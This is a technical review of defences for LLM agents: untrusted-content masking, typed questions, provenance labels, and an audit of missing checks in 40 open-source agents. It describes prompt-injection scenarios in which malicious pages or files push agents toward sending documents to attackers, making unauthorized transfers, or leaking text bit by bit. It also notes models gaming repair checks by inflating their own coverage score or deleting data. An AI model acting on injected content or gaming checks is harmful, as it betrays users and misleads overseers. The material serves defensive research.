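A developer has to design a handoff schema before the agent runs, which is difficult for a web agent because the developer cannot know in advance what the agent will need to ask. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lets the acting model write its own typed questions during the task.

The program replaces every untrusted part of a page, such as a comment or a review, with a labelled placeholder. The acting model receives the rest of the page and can still click on its buttons. To learn about a hidden part, it submits the placeholder's label, a question and a return type (Boolean, integer, floating-point number, enum or date). The reading model may write a few sentences of reasoning, but ordinary code passes on only the final answer, and only if it fits the type.

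Because the acting model chooses the type, the program limits its choices. The model must set a minimum and a maximum for each integer or floating-point question. An enum may have at most ten options, and the agent may question each part of a page at most five times per task. Without these caps, the acting model could ask for a text one letter at a time and reassemble the attacker's words. Five enum answers carry at most 5 × log2(10), or about 17 bits. Numeric answers can carry more, because the acting model decides how wide the range is.

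Nikolić and colleagues tested the system with three models on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. Half of the tasks required information from untrusted parts of the page. With the defence, the agents completed about as many tasks of both kinds as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the median cost. About 15% of tasks cost less, perhaps because the hidden content no longer distracted the agent.

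The security test used attacks with 12 different goals, planted in GitLab, a website for managing code. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent, 8% against one with a warning in its prompt, and never against the masked one. All three agents completed every ordinary task when there was no attack.

These results depend on correct labels for the untrusted parts. Site owners would ideally supply them, and 15 to 30 rules covered each of the three real sites the team labelled by hand. When the team deliberately left one important element unmasked, 6% of attacks succeeded, which is similar to the rate for the prompt warning given the wide margins of error. A language model could also label a page automatically from its structure alone, with all the text removed. It missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% of them on Booking.com and 10.5% on GitLab.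 Automatic labels therefore reduce the risk on an unlabelled site but don't guarantee security.

### Valid answers that are false

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If one model reads the files and also holds the email tool, a malicious file could make that model send other documents to the attacker. In the safer design, a separate model call reads each file and returns a Boolean for whether the file is an invoice. The agent then sends the files marked "true".

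A malicious file can still cause the model to classify it as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because the attacker could have achieved the same result by supplying a real invoice. Reading each file in a separate call is essential because it limits a malicious file to controlling its own answer. If a single call read 200 files and returned a list of Booleans, one malicious file could change every answer, even though the schema would be just as strict. The accounting department also receives the malicious file, so any agent it uses to read attachments needs its own protection.

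A false answer is more serious when the agent must pick one item from several. Nikolić and colleagues asked a language model to find harmful outcomes on GitLab, assuming an attacker could make the reading model return any valid answer. Most outcomes only prevented the agent from finishing its task. The two that affected security were changing the wrong project and giving the wrong person access to a project. In both cases, the agent checked candidates one at a time and acted on the first one that returned "true".

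One suggested defense is to check all the candidates and treat more than one "true" as a sign of tampering. This adds a postcondition to the contract: exactly one candidate must match. An attacker could still block the task by causing a second match, but the agent would stop instead of acting on the wrong project.

A more general protection is to track where each value came from. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and is asked to pay it on Tuesday. The account number on the invoice may be valid but belong to an attacker. SPA labels every value with how confidential and how trustworthy it is. A value computed from several others gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them, and saved values keep their labels. If the payment tool requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects Tuesday's plan before running any of it.

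The labels also apply to decisions. If a plan pays a bill only when the reading model returns "true", the payment depends on untrusted text even if the account number is trusted. SPA therefore gives every step inside that branch the lower level of trust.

### Explicit failure values and rejected plans

In SPA, the acting model is a planner that writes a complete plan before any tool runs and sees none of the results. Each request to the reading model includes a JSON Schema for the answer. Unlike a handoff, the answer may contain free text, because only the plan's later steps use it. Those steps need to know when the reading model found nothing, so SPA's instructions to the planner show how to include an explicit failure value. For a search for a storage bin in a warehouse, the answer has this form:

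```
found:  true or false
bin:    the bin's code, aisle and capacity, or null
```

The plan checks `found` before it uses `bin`, so `found` serves the same purpose as "unknown" in the email labels. SPA tells the reading model to use a failure value when the schema has one, but it does not require every schema to include one. The masking system tells its reading model to return `null` when it cannot determine an enum option.

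SPA ends the request if an answer breaks its schema. It also does not send a rejected plan back to the planner for correction, since repeated attempts could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes the check. Failing closed this strictly causes many legitimate tasks to fail.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, messaging, travel and banking. Without the trust and confidentiality checks, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks, and four of 949 attacks (0.4%) succeeded. All four passed through the reading model's answers in one banking task, causing three unauthorized transfers and a password change. With the checks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of tasks. The checks rejected about 53% of all runs, mostly because a plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required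 trusted input.

In a second version, Girrens and Wang split the same tasks over several requests, so the agent had to reuse saved results. The checks lowered task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. The benchmark counted two successful attacks with the checks on, but SPA had rejected the plan in both runs. The planner could see a description of each saved result but not its contents, and still retrieved the right one about 90% of the time when it was available.

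The tests did not include a conventional agent, so they show how much the label checks reduce usefulness, but not how much planning without seeing results does. They do suggest that preventing false answers from causing harm reduces usefulness more than preventing injected instructions does. A real invoice also comes from outside the organization, so SPA rejects it along with the forged one. Girrens and Wang suggest treating a value as more trustworthy once it passes an explicit check. For example, the program could trust the payment account if it matches a list of known suppliers.

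### Tasks that need free text

The GitLab tests give one estimate of how often typed answers are not enough. The agents declared four of 41 kinds of task (about 10%) unsolvable without free text. Three required the names or the email address of a project's main contributors, and one required changing a title in the code. The share would be lower for an agent that mostly filters lists and much higher for one that answers customers' letters.

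Needing text is not always the same as needing the acting model to read it:

| Task | Information the acting model needs | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Show only unread emails | None of the untrusted text | No question |
| Count the steps in an article | A number | Integer with a range |
| Copy a meeting's location into a calendar | None, but the text has to reach the calendar | Opaque variable |
| Choose a repair for a reported bug | Which of the available plans fits best | Number of the plan |
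| Edit a title in a hidden code file | The contents of the file | Free text |

The three GitLab tasks about contributors might also work with opaque variables, because the user needs to read the names but the acting model does not. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a similar idea to job applications. The acting model writes a summary with blanks, such as "candidate X has Y more years of experience", and ordinary code fills them with values from separate readings of each application. An applicant can't change the wording but can still get a false number into a blank.

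Some designs restrict the text without limiting it to a fixed set of choices. For a coding agent that needs third-party documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting the documentation to a strict description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. A 30-character name made from letters, digits and underscores can still carry about 179 bits, nine times as much as the ten email labels, so they call a successful injection unlikely rather than impossible.

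The masking system asks a person for help only after the acting model declares that the task can't be solved with typed questions. The reading model may then answer in free text. The user sees the question, the original content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer. With this fallback, the agent completed as many GitLab tasks as an undefended one.

The system's security now depends on the user not approving malicious text. Nikolić and colleagues state this assumption but did not test it, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Suppose an agent handles 200 tasks a day and 10% need approval. At one minute each, the 20 approvals take 20 minutes a day. If one in 1,000 of the answers sent for approval is malicious, the reviewer sees one about every 50 working days and approves nearly everything in between,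 which makes the malicious answer easier to miss.

A model reads non-printing characters that a screen does not show, so even a careful reviewer can miss them. Ordinary code can remove them before anyone sees the answer. As an alternative that needs less vigilance, Nikolić and colleagues also suggest showing the acting model the text but restricting its tools from then on, for example by preventing it from leaving the page. The agent would ask the user only if it could not finish the task under those restrictions.

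## Contracts around model calls in 40 open-source agents

Unlike the agents in the previous section, most agents that people download and run were not originally designed around typed answers. Weng and colleagues examined 40 popular open-source agents, including the coding assistants Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They found 496 call sites, or places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply, in 13.4 million lines of code. They then compared the checks at each call site with the checks it needs.

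Earlier studies found many faults in programs of this kind. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, studied 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with document retrieval, and 77% had more than three types of integration defect. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) describes programs that parse a reply as structured data without enforcing a schema. It recommends checking the result even with a schema, because the model may refuse. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) continues that work. Such studies search code for known bad practices, but code alone doesn't show which checks are missing, so Weng and colleagues also needed a separate statement of what each call should guarantee.

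### From a reply to its uses

One model reply often serves several purposes. In TradingAgents, a financial agent, a single call produces both a choice of tools to run and a report for other agents to read. Weng and colleagues therefore split each reply into "typed outputs", where a type is a pair of labels rather than a data type such as integer. The first label is the model's task, such as select, classify, extract or generate. The second is how the program uses the result, such as showing it to a user, storing it, feeding it to another model or running it as code. An output can have several uses, and each use needs a source-code location as evidence.

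An output is decision-relevant if it can affect which operations run next (control flow) or if the program executes it. Of the 917 outputs, 437 (48%) are decision-relevant. This count is based on where outputs can go, so it includes outputs that change nothing on a particular run.

Of the 437 decision-relevant outputs, 175 (40%) are free text written by the model, with no fixed set of values. The programs execute 66 of these as code and use the other 109 only to decide what to do next. For example, when a reply names files, the coding assistant Aider adds all of them to the conversation.

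People usually don't see decision-relevant outputs before they take effect, because 73% of them go only to the program or to other models. An output can also affect a decision indirectly, by becoming part of another model's prompt. STORM, the research agent with the topic gate, has chains of up to 12 such steps. Counting outputs that reach a decision this way raises the decision-relevant share from 48% to 54%.

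### Three levels of assurance

A constraint can apply before the call, in the prompt or after the reply. Weng and colleagues also give each constraint an assurance level, which describes how strongly the program enforces it. Suppose the support desk has a model that drafts replies and must never issue a refund:

| Assurance level | How the desk could apply the rule | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
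| Prompt-only | The prompt tells the model not to issue refunds | A model error or an injected instruction |
| Code-checked | The program rejects any reply that requests a refund | A bug in the check |
| Capability-bound | The code that runs tools for this call has no access to the refund tool | Nothing the model writes |

The desk reaches the third level only if the code that runs tools rejects the refund tool's name. If the desk just leaves the tool off the list it sends to the model, a model that guesses the name can still use it.

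The 40 programs contain 5,017 constraints, of which 70.5% are code-checked and 7.6% are capability-bound. Of the constraints in the prompt, 67% are only requests to the model. Code cannot check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but 268 of them concern form, which code can always check. For example, the prompt for the market analyst in TradingAgents specifies at most eight indicators with exact names, but the program checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

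Code checks 97% of the constraints that apply after the model replies. The most common mechanisms extract the usable part of a reply (557 constraints) or handle errors and retries (479). Only 114 constraints check a value against an allowed list or range. The code therefore does more to keep the program running than to limit what the model can make it do. Of the 23 systems with enough constraints on both decision-relevant and other calls to compare, 18 protect the decision-relevant calls no better than the others.

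### Deriving the expected contract

To find missing checks, Weng and colleagues used four language model agents, each with access to different information:

1. The first agent reads the code and writes a specification of what the call must achieve, what it receives, how the program uses the result and which variations are legitimate. Every statement must stay true if a developer replaces the current prompt, parser, checks and fallback.
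2. The second agent sees only the specification. It lists ways in which the call could fail and proposes constraints to prevent them.
3. The third agent sees only the code and lists the constraints that the program already applies, with file names and line numbers.
4. The fourth agent receives the specification and both lists, and judges whether the program satisfies each expected constraint.

The second agent must justify each constraint with an example of a failure that could happen without it. Each constraint must also allow every legitimate variation and cover something the other constraints do not. For a topic gate, an expected constraint might be that only an explicit approval lets a topic through. The example failure would be the program treating a refusal as approval.

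The separation between agents matters because someone who reads the code first may assume that its checks are the ones it needs. Since one call can have several responsibilities, the agents wrote a contract for each of 579 responsibilities. These contracts contain 2,699 expected constraints, which received the following verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The program enforces the constraint on every path, as strongly as required | 37% |
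| Partial | It covers only some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Misplaced | It enforces the constraint too late or too weakly | 4% |
| Missing | It has nothing corresponding to the constraint | 15% |
| Conflicting | It allows what the constraint forbids | 5% |

The programs fail to meet 63% of the expected constraints, mostly because their checks are incomplete. The failure rate is highest after the model replies, at 72%, even though the programs have a lot of code there. For example, a program may check that a reply parses but not that the model was allowed to choose the action in it. Of the constraints that need a capability boundary, the programs enforce only 25% at that level. They rely on a code check for another 40% and on the prompt for 8%.

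At 82% of call sites, code checks something both before and after the call, but only 26 of the 492 sites with expected constraints (5.3%) meet their whole contract. Meeting the whole contract is a strict test because these sites average about 5.5 expected constraints. Even if programs satisfied a random 90% of constraints, only about 56% of sites with that many would satisfy all of them. The median site satisfies one third of its contract, which is stronger evidence that the checks fall well short.

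### The ten gap patterns

Weng and colleagues sorted the 1,697 gaps by cause and found that ten patterns account for 99% of them. The last column below counts the gaps most important for security, where enforcing the missing constraint would break or narrow a path from a bad reply to a harmful effect.

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Gaps | Systems | Security-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | The program makes the call without checking its inputs | 330 | 34 | 3 |
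| Over-broad authority | The model has more tools than the task needs | 90 | 27 | 10 |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out part of the task | 242 | 32 | 8 |
| Faulty request assembly | The program alters inputs or fails to mark off untrusted text | 93 | 27 | 12 |
| Partial format check | The program checks only part of the format | 249 | 32 | 11 |
| Unchecked content | The program accepts the content as it is | 253 | 34 | 20 |
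| Fail-open handling | An invalid reply leads to a default instead of a rejection | 146 | 30 | 1 |
| Unvalidated action | The program runs an action that was not on offer | 138 | 28 | 23 |
| Prompt-only check | The program requests something that it should check | 43 | 12 | 2 |
| Path-dependent check | The check covers only the main path | 101 | 28 | 23 |

An unvalidated action is usually a missing value set. Suppose the support desk offers a model two tools, one to look up orders and one to draft replies, while the whole program also has a refund tool. If the model names the refund tool, a check that the tool exists will pass. The program needs a postcondition that compares the name with the tools offered in this particular request:

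```
reply.tool is in tools_offered_in_this_request
```

This value set can change with every call, so the program has to keep the list it sent and check the reply against it. Goose, a general-purpose agent, accepts tool names that it did not offer the model. In JARVIS, another general-purpose agent, the model invented identifiers that happened to match tools in the full catalogue, so the program selected a tool outside the intended group in all five test runs, with no attacker involved.

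Partial checks are harder to notice because the code appears to handle the problem. STORM can write an empty section into an article because it doesn't check that the section has content. SWE-agent, a coding agent, enforces its limit of one action per reply only when the model uses function calls, so a developer who tests only function calls would conclude that the limit works.

A check can also test the wrong property. Codewhale, another coding agent, looks for a marker that introduces code, but finding the marker doesn't establish that anyone approved running the code. During testing, a model refused a request but mentioned the marker in its explanation, and Codewhale ran two fragments of that explanation as Python.

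### Unsafe defaults

Fail-open handling accounts for 57 of the 130 conflicting verdicts (44%). Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. The model must return "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the program returns "allow". Five of the function's six return paths allow the call, and the program can deny it only after parsing a reply.

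Two later guards in Gemini CLI fail closed if a safety check raises an error, but they never take effect here because the earlier function converts the error into an ordinary approval. A better design would return a separate "check failed" value, so the guards could detect the failure and block the action.

Weng and colleagues use the pattern's name more broadly than the usual sense of failing open, to include any code that replaces an invalid reply with a default or passes a failure on as a normal result. In JARVIS, for example, the program makes no tool call if the reply lacks the word "yes". This is the cautious choice, but the program handles a deliberate "no" and an unreadable reply identically. An operator would need to distinguish them to notice that a model has stopped answering properly.

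### Repairing STORM's topic gate

The prompt for STORM's topic gate requests "Yes." for an acceptable topic, or "No." followed by the number of the rule that the topic breaks. In simplified form, the code is:

```
try:
    reply = ask_model(topic)
    if reply.startswith("No"):
        return "Rejected"
except Exception:
    return "Rejected"
return "Approved"
```

The prompt asks for two kinds of answer, but the code recognises only one of them.

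The fix is to accept "yes" and "no" and reject everything else. The prompt should now ask for one word. If STORM's message to the user still needs the rule number, the model can return it in a separate field that doesn't affect the decision.

```
try:
    reply = ask_model(topic)
    verdict = reply.strip().rstrip(".").lower()
except Exception:
    verdict = "error"

if verdict == "yes":
    return "Approved"
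if verdict == "no":
    return "Rejected: inappropriate topic"

log(topic, verdict)
return "Rejected: the check failed"
```

The third line removes surrounding spaces and a final full stop, then converts the reply to lower case. This repair is safe because the code compares the whole reply with the accepted values, instead of looking for "yes" somewhere inside it. The two versions handle replies as follows:

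| Reply | Original gate | Repaired gate |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Approves | Approves |
| "No." | Rejects | Rejects |
| "no" | Approves | Rejects as a normal "no" |
| "I can't help with that request." | Approves | Rejects and logs a failed check |
| An empty reply | Approves | Rejects and logs a failed check |
| "Not a problem, this topic is fine." | Rejects | Rejects and logs a failed check |
| No reply because the call raised an error | Rejects | Rejects and logs a failed check |

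The system in *CausalOdyssey* (2026), which finds information on rare diseases, received empty replies from its model, Gemma 4 26B. Unless the request explicitly switched off the model's thinking mode, the reasoning went to a separate field and the reply field came back empty, without an error. The developers now switch the mode off in every request, and the system uses a deterministic fallback if a call still fails. A gate written like STORM's would approve every topic if it received empty replies.

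Refusals are especially dangerous in a gate because a model is most likely to refuse when a topic is inappropriate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are neither "yes" nor "no". Six are refusals to discuss harmful topics, and four are oddly worded approvals of harmless ones. The original gate lets all six harmful topics through. The repaired gate stops them but also rejects the four harmless topics. Those four users see a message that the check failed, so they know they can try again.

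An enforced schema with the same two values would prevent most odd wordings, but the program would still need to reject by default when the model refuses, the reply is cut off or the call fails. Neither version can detect a wrong "Yes." about a harmful topic, because that reply is valid.

### Which gaps caused harm

Weng and colleagues screened all 1,697 gaps and excluded 1,407 (83%) as posing no security threat. Of these, 716 arose before the model replied, and other checks stopped the bad value in another 303 cases. The remaining exclusions include values that never reach security-relevant code. The screening also excluded gaps that only caused a failed run or a poorer result, so it understates the problem for someone who just needs the agent to work.

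That left 290 exploitable gaps. For 176 of them, enforcing the missing constraint would not have blocked the harmful path. The other 114 are security-relevant, and all but one fit one of the ten patterns in the table. These 114 gaps come from 60 mechanisms, each with its own cause and location. Five need only a model error, 17 can start with either an error or an attack, and the rest require an attacker.

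The table also shows that a pattern's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. Unvalidated actions account for 138 gaps, 23 of them security-relevant, whereas fail-open handling accounts for 146, only one of which is security-relevant. This may be partly because the screening excluded faults that appear only in a non-default configuration, and Gemini CLI's policy check is off by default. The low count is therefore weak evidence that unsafe defaults are harmless, particularly for users who rely on an optional safety feature. The counts do suggest that developers with limited time should first check which actions a model may choose.

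In testing, 38 of the 60 mechanisms triggered, 36 with a real model and two without a model call. Weng and colleagues tried up to ten versions of each test and stopped at the first success, which they then repeated five times. The results show that these failures can happen but give no reliable estimate of how often. The researchers also tested every system with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, whereas users may run models that make different mistakes.

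The 22 mechanisms that did not trigger are not necessarily safe. In 15 cases, the model or its provider's safety layer declined to produce the harmful value. A developer who switches to another model could lose that protection without changing any code.

For each of the 38 mechanisms that triggered, Weng and colleagues wrote the smallest code change that would enforce the missing constraint. The changes ranged from 1 to 366 lines. They stopped the original test in all 38 cases and a variation of it in 35, but only 23 fully solved the problem. Some of the others required a judgment about meaning that a fixed rule could not make, and some needed a stronger barrier around code that the agent runs. Existing unit tests could run offline for only 19 of the 38 fixes. All 19 passed, but there is less evidence that the other fixes preserve normal behaviour. Weng and colleagues privately reported all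 38 mechanisms and their fixes to the developers.

They also tested three fixes that only labelled untrusted content in the prompt. These were less dependable than checks in code. The label removed the problem in one case and made no difference in another. In the third, the model had not produced the harmful behaviour even without the label.

### How reliable the expected contracts are

The 63% figure depends on whether the expected contracts contain the right requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them, and it also powered the agents that wrote the specifications, read the code and made the comparisons. The agents worked in separate contexts, so they couldn't copy each other's work, but they could still make the same errors that the model tends to repeat. Three of the study's authors reviewed the results. Two judged each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They made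 17,428 judgments in total, correcting mistakes and adding items the model had missed.

People are more easily biased when they review a model's suggestions than when they answer from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations. Without suggestions, the labels chosen by a majority covered 40% of those GPT-4 had chosen. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. The share of labels on which all five reviewers agreed also rose, from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance.

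Those reviewers were crowdworkers doing a subjective task. Weng and colleagues were probably harder to sway because they had more expertise, written criteria and a concrete failure to assess for each proposed constraint. They may still have accepted some plausible constraints that they would not have written themselves. Programmers could test this by writing the contracts they expect for a sample of call sites without seeing the model's versions.

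The reviewers also checked whether each specification was neutral, meaning free of details copied from the existing code. They flagged 48 as not neutral, and excluding these changed the gap rate by less than one percentage point. Of the expected constraints, 15% have no counterpart in the code, which would be unlikely if the model had copied them from it. These results are good evidence against copying, but they do not rule out specifications that require too much, which would make the gap rate too high.

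Another difficulty concerns the measure of agreement. If two reviewers approve nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if they cannot identify the same problems. Two common statistics try to correct for this, and both have the form

```
(a − c) / (1 − c)
```

where *a* is the share of items on which the reviewers agree and *c* is a correction for chance. If each reviewer approves a share π of the items, Cohen's kappa uses c = π² + (1 − π)², while Gwet's AC1 uses c = 2π(1 − π). When π is 0.9, the correction is 0.82 for kappa but only 0.18 for AC1.

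Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, show how much the choice of agreement statistic matters. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 items and flag the other ten, but never flag the same item. They agree on 80 items, the lowest number possible with those approval rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, which looks like good agreement.

Weng and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on almost everything, a problem that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* also discusses. They publish both figures, so readers can see where agreement is weak. For the neutrality review of 537 specifications, AC1 is 0.92 and kappa is 0.33. If both reviewers flagged specifications at the same rate, these figures imply that they agreed on about 93% of the specifications and that each flagged about 30, with only about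 11 flagged by both. The reviewers therefore agreed much more consistently on which specifications were acceptable than on which were faulty.

The reviewers agreed more on the final verdicts, where AC1 and kappa are both 0.96, than on the expected contracts, where AC1 is 0.95 and kappa is 0.60. Given a specification and an expected constraint, they almost always agreed on whether the code satisfied it, so most of the remaining doubt is about which constraints the code should have had to satisfy.

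The choice of systems also affects the averages. Weng and colleagues examined one version each of agents with more than 5,000 GitHub stars. Commercial agents with private code may have better or worse checks. Some systems also count far more than others. JARVIS has 57 call sites and STORM has 40, together about a fifth of the total, while Codex has two. The main finding does not depend on JARVIS and STORM, because each of the 40 systems left between 33% and 85% of expected constraints unmet, and 33 of them left more than half unmet.

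## Contracts written in code around a learned component

Each call site in those 40 agents has its own mix of parsing, checks and default values, so a developer has to read all of it to learn what the program accepts. A library can instead give the contract a fixed place in the code. SymbolicAI, a Python library from the Austrian company ExtensityAI, does this with a decorator, which is a line written above a class to wrap extra code around that class. Claudiu Leoveanu-Condrei, who works at the company, adapted the feature from Meyer's Design by Contract and introduced it on his blog in *Taming Uncertainty* (futurisold, 2025).

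### The SymbolicAI decorator

The feature's documentation, ExtensityAI's *Contracts*, includes an example class that answers questions from a set of documents. Its input type holds a question, a list of documents and a maximum number of quotations. Its output type holds an answer, the quotations that support it and a coverage score from 0 to 1, the model's own estimate of how much of the answer the quotations support. The library adds each field's English description to the prompt, so it uses the same declaration to instruct the model and to check the form of its reply.

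The developer writes up to four functions, which run in this order:

1. `pre` checks the input. In the example, the question must not be empty and there must be at least one document.
2. `act`, which is optional, prepares the input with ordinary code. Here it picks the three documents that share the most words with the question and takes up to two sentences from each.
3. `post` checks the output that the model has written from the prepared input. It rejects an empty answer or a coverage score below a minimum.
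4. `forward` returns a value to the caller.

If `pre` or `post` finds a violation, it raises an exception with an explanation, such as "Coverage score 0.40 is below the minimum 0.60." The library can send this explanation to the model and ask for a corrected version. By default, it repairs outputs but not inputs, tries up to five times and shows the model only the latest error. Showing earlier errors too may keep the model from repeating a mistake, but a long list can confuse it. The waits before the first three retries add up to about 3.5 seconds, so the default settings would not suit the support desk's two-second limit.

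Suppose the minimum coverage is 0.6. A call can then go one of three ways:

| Step | Success | Repair | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pre` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `act` | Selects sentences | Selects sentences | Selects sentences |
| Model's first output | Coverage 0.90 | Coverage 0.40 | Coverage 0.40 |
| `post` | Passes | Fails, then passes a version with coverage 0.70 | Fails on every attempt |
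| `contract_successful` | True | True | False |
| Input to `forward` | Selected sentences | Selected sentences | Original question and documents |
| Caller receives | The answer | The repaired answer | A message that the system is not confident enough to answer |

The repair may not have improved the answer. The model supplies the coverage score, so the easiest way for it to satisfy the error message is to change only the score, from 0.40 to 0.70. The example also requires a quotation only when the score is at least 0.8, so an answer with a score of 0.70 and no quotations would pass. The output type specifies exact quotations, but the example has no code that compares them with the documents. A better `post` would check that each quotation appears word for word in the document it cites.

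### A fallback that accepts bad input

The library runs `forward` whether or not the contract succeeded. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, explains that this keeps a contract failure from stopping the system. The developer's code in `forward` has to read `contract_successful` and return the checked result, return a default value or raise an error. An early version returned the result automatically, but Leoveanu-Condrei removed this behavior so that developers had to decide what happens after a failure.

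In Meyer's method, a routine may assume that its precondition holds. Here, `forward` runs even on inputs that `pre` has rejected, so the fallback has to handle every input of the right type, while the model has to handle only those that pass `pre`.

ExtensityAI's own example, which OpenAI's o3 model wrote from the documentation and tests, breaks this rule. In simplified form, its `forward` function is:

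```
if self.contract_successful and self.contract_result:
    return self.contract_result

first_doc = input.documents[0]
return not_confident_answer(quote=first_sentence(first_doc))
```

If a caller supplies no documents, `pre` rejects the input. The example has input repair switched on, so the library prompts the model to correct the empty list, which the model can do only by inventing a document. If the repair fails, `forward` receives the original empty list, tries to read its first item and crashes. When there is a document, the fallback attaches the document's first sentence as evidence, even if that sentence is irrelevant to the question.

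A safer fallback would return the message with an empty list of quotations and use nothing from the input. It would also be unaffected by a contradiction in the documentation about what `forward` receives after a failure in `post`. One passage says it receives the input as modified by `act`, while the detailed description says it receives the original. If it receives the modified input, the example's current fallback would crash after a failure in `post` too, because that input has no `documents` field. Developers can find such faults by testing the fallback, for each rule in `pre`, with an input that breaks the rule.

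The library runs `post` on the model's output but checks only the type of the value that `forward` returns. The fallback can therefore be returned with a coverage score of 0, though `post` requires at least 0.6. `post` also doesn't check edits made to a successful result inside `forward`, such as the text that one of ExtensityAI's examples adds to the answer. A setting called `graceful` removes the final type check too, so the caller may receive something with a completely different structure.

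A fallback can also hide the failure. In the blog post's example, a model extracts facts from a legal document and returns `None` if it finds none. The recommended fallback also returns `None`, so a caller that checks only the output cannot distinguish a document in which the model found no facts from a failed output contract. A separate status would let the caller distinguish the two cases.

### Results from contract-based repair

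Leoveanu-Condrei's paper gives no measured results, but it proposes estimating a contract's success rate as the share of runs that pass every check. To simplify the calculation, it groups the checks and multiplies the groups' success rates as if they were independent, though it notes they may not be. If three groups each pass in 90% of runs, multiplying gives 72.9%, but the true rate is 90% if the groups always fail together and 70% if no two ever fail in the same run. Counting the runs that pass every check gives the right figure without assuming independence.

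The paper also calls two agents functionally equivalent with respect to a contract if both satisfy it. They may still differ in ways the contract doesn't cover. For example, a program that labels every email "normal" satisfies the support desk's original contract as well as a good classifier does.

*HyDRA* (Kaiser, Leoveanu-Condrei and colleagues, 2025) uses SymbolicAI contracts to build knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (artificial blood vessel, uses material, Teflon). A model first writes an ontology, a list of the classes and relations the graph may contain. Contracts check, for instance, that every class has a valid parent and that no class is its own ancestor. A model then extracts triples from the documents, and further checks reject any that do not fit the ontology.

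Kaiser and colleagues compared this system with a baseline that extracted triples without an ontology. GPT-4.1 then answered 143 biomedical engineering questions using each graph. The figures are averages of three runs:

| Model that built the graph | Correct with ontology | Correct without | Building time with | Building time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3% | 95.1% | 83 min | 34 min |
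| o4-mini | 42.0% | 97.2% | 112 min | 36 min |
| o3 | 61.5% | 97.9% | 312 min | 70 min |

The test favoured the baseline, which could store the answers almost directly because both graphs came from the benchmark's own questions and answers. HyDRA generated its ontology from a short description of the field, without seeing that data, so the ontology couldn't represent many of the details. Kaiser and colleagues expect HyDRA to do better on questions that combine several facts, but they had no benchmark to test this. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts, because only HyDRA had an ontology. Still, the low scores suggest that a contract can ensure that every stored fact is well formed while excluding facts that users need.

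Kaiser and colleagues found that when models were asked to repair a set of triples with many violations, they often deleted most of the offending triples instead of correcting them. An empty list contains no violations, so this kind of repair needs a rule about what the model may remove. Kaiser and colleagues suggest giving the model a few errors at a time, which costs more, or having it return only changes to its earlier output.

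Some repairs did not need a model. HyDRA sometimes received a triple with its subject and object reversed, and at first it had the model regenerate the whole set. It now swaps the two in ordinary code if the swapped triple breaks no rules. This is faster and leaves the other triples unchanged, although the swapped triple could still be false.

### Seam contracts

SymbolicAI attaches its contract to one class. Nicolas Schuler's dissertation plan, *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components* (2026), instead proposes attaching contracts to the connections between components. It defines a "seam" as a point where a rule-based part of the system starts to treat a learned output as a fact, a constraint or an action.

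Suppose a delivery robot's camera model reports a pedestrian, and a rule-based planner has to decide whether to slow down, stop or take another route. The model could send the planner this object:

```
label:        "pedestrian"
probability:  0.92
distance:     12.4 m
measured_at:  10:15:03.2
calibration:  "cal-17"
vocabulary:   "road-users-4"
```

The typed boundary object is the first of a seam contract's four elements. The versioned constraint bundle contains the rules for using the object, such as a maximum age of 0.2 seconds and a list of approved calibration records. The monitor checks each object against the current bundle and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, if the object breaks a rule. The decision trace records the bundle's version, the rules checked, the evidence and the action taken.

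Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, give a formal definition, which in simplified notation is:

```
seam(input object, constraint bundle v) = (output object, status, trace)
```

The last three fields of the boundary object cover assumptions that an ordinary type omits. A type can require `probability` to be between 0 and 1, but 0.92 satisfies that rule whether or not the model is well calibrated. If it is, about 92% of the objects it scores at 0.92 are pedestrians. If only 70% are, the planner will rely on the model too much.

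Freshness depends on when the planner uses the object, as with SOL's expiring predictions. If the robot and the pedestrian approach each other at a combined speed of 3 m/s, a distance measured two seconds ago is wrong by 6 m. The vocabulary field identifies an agreed list of labels and their meanings. Without it, a new camera model might label cyclists "pedestrians", and the planner would apply the wrong rules to them.

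A monitor can check only part of each assumption while the robot is running:

| Assumption | What the monitor can check | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The calibration record is on the approved list | The probabilities match the true frequencies |
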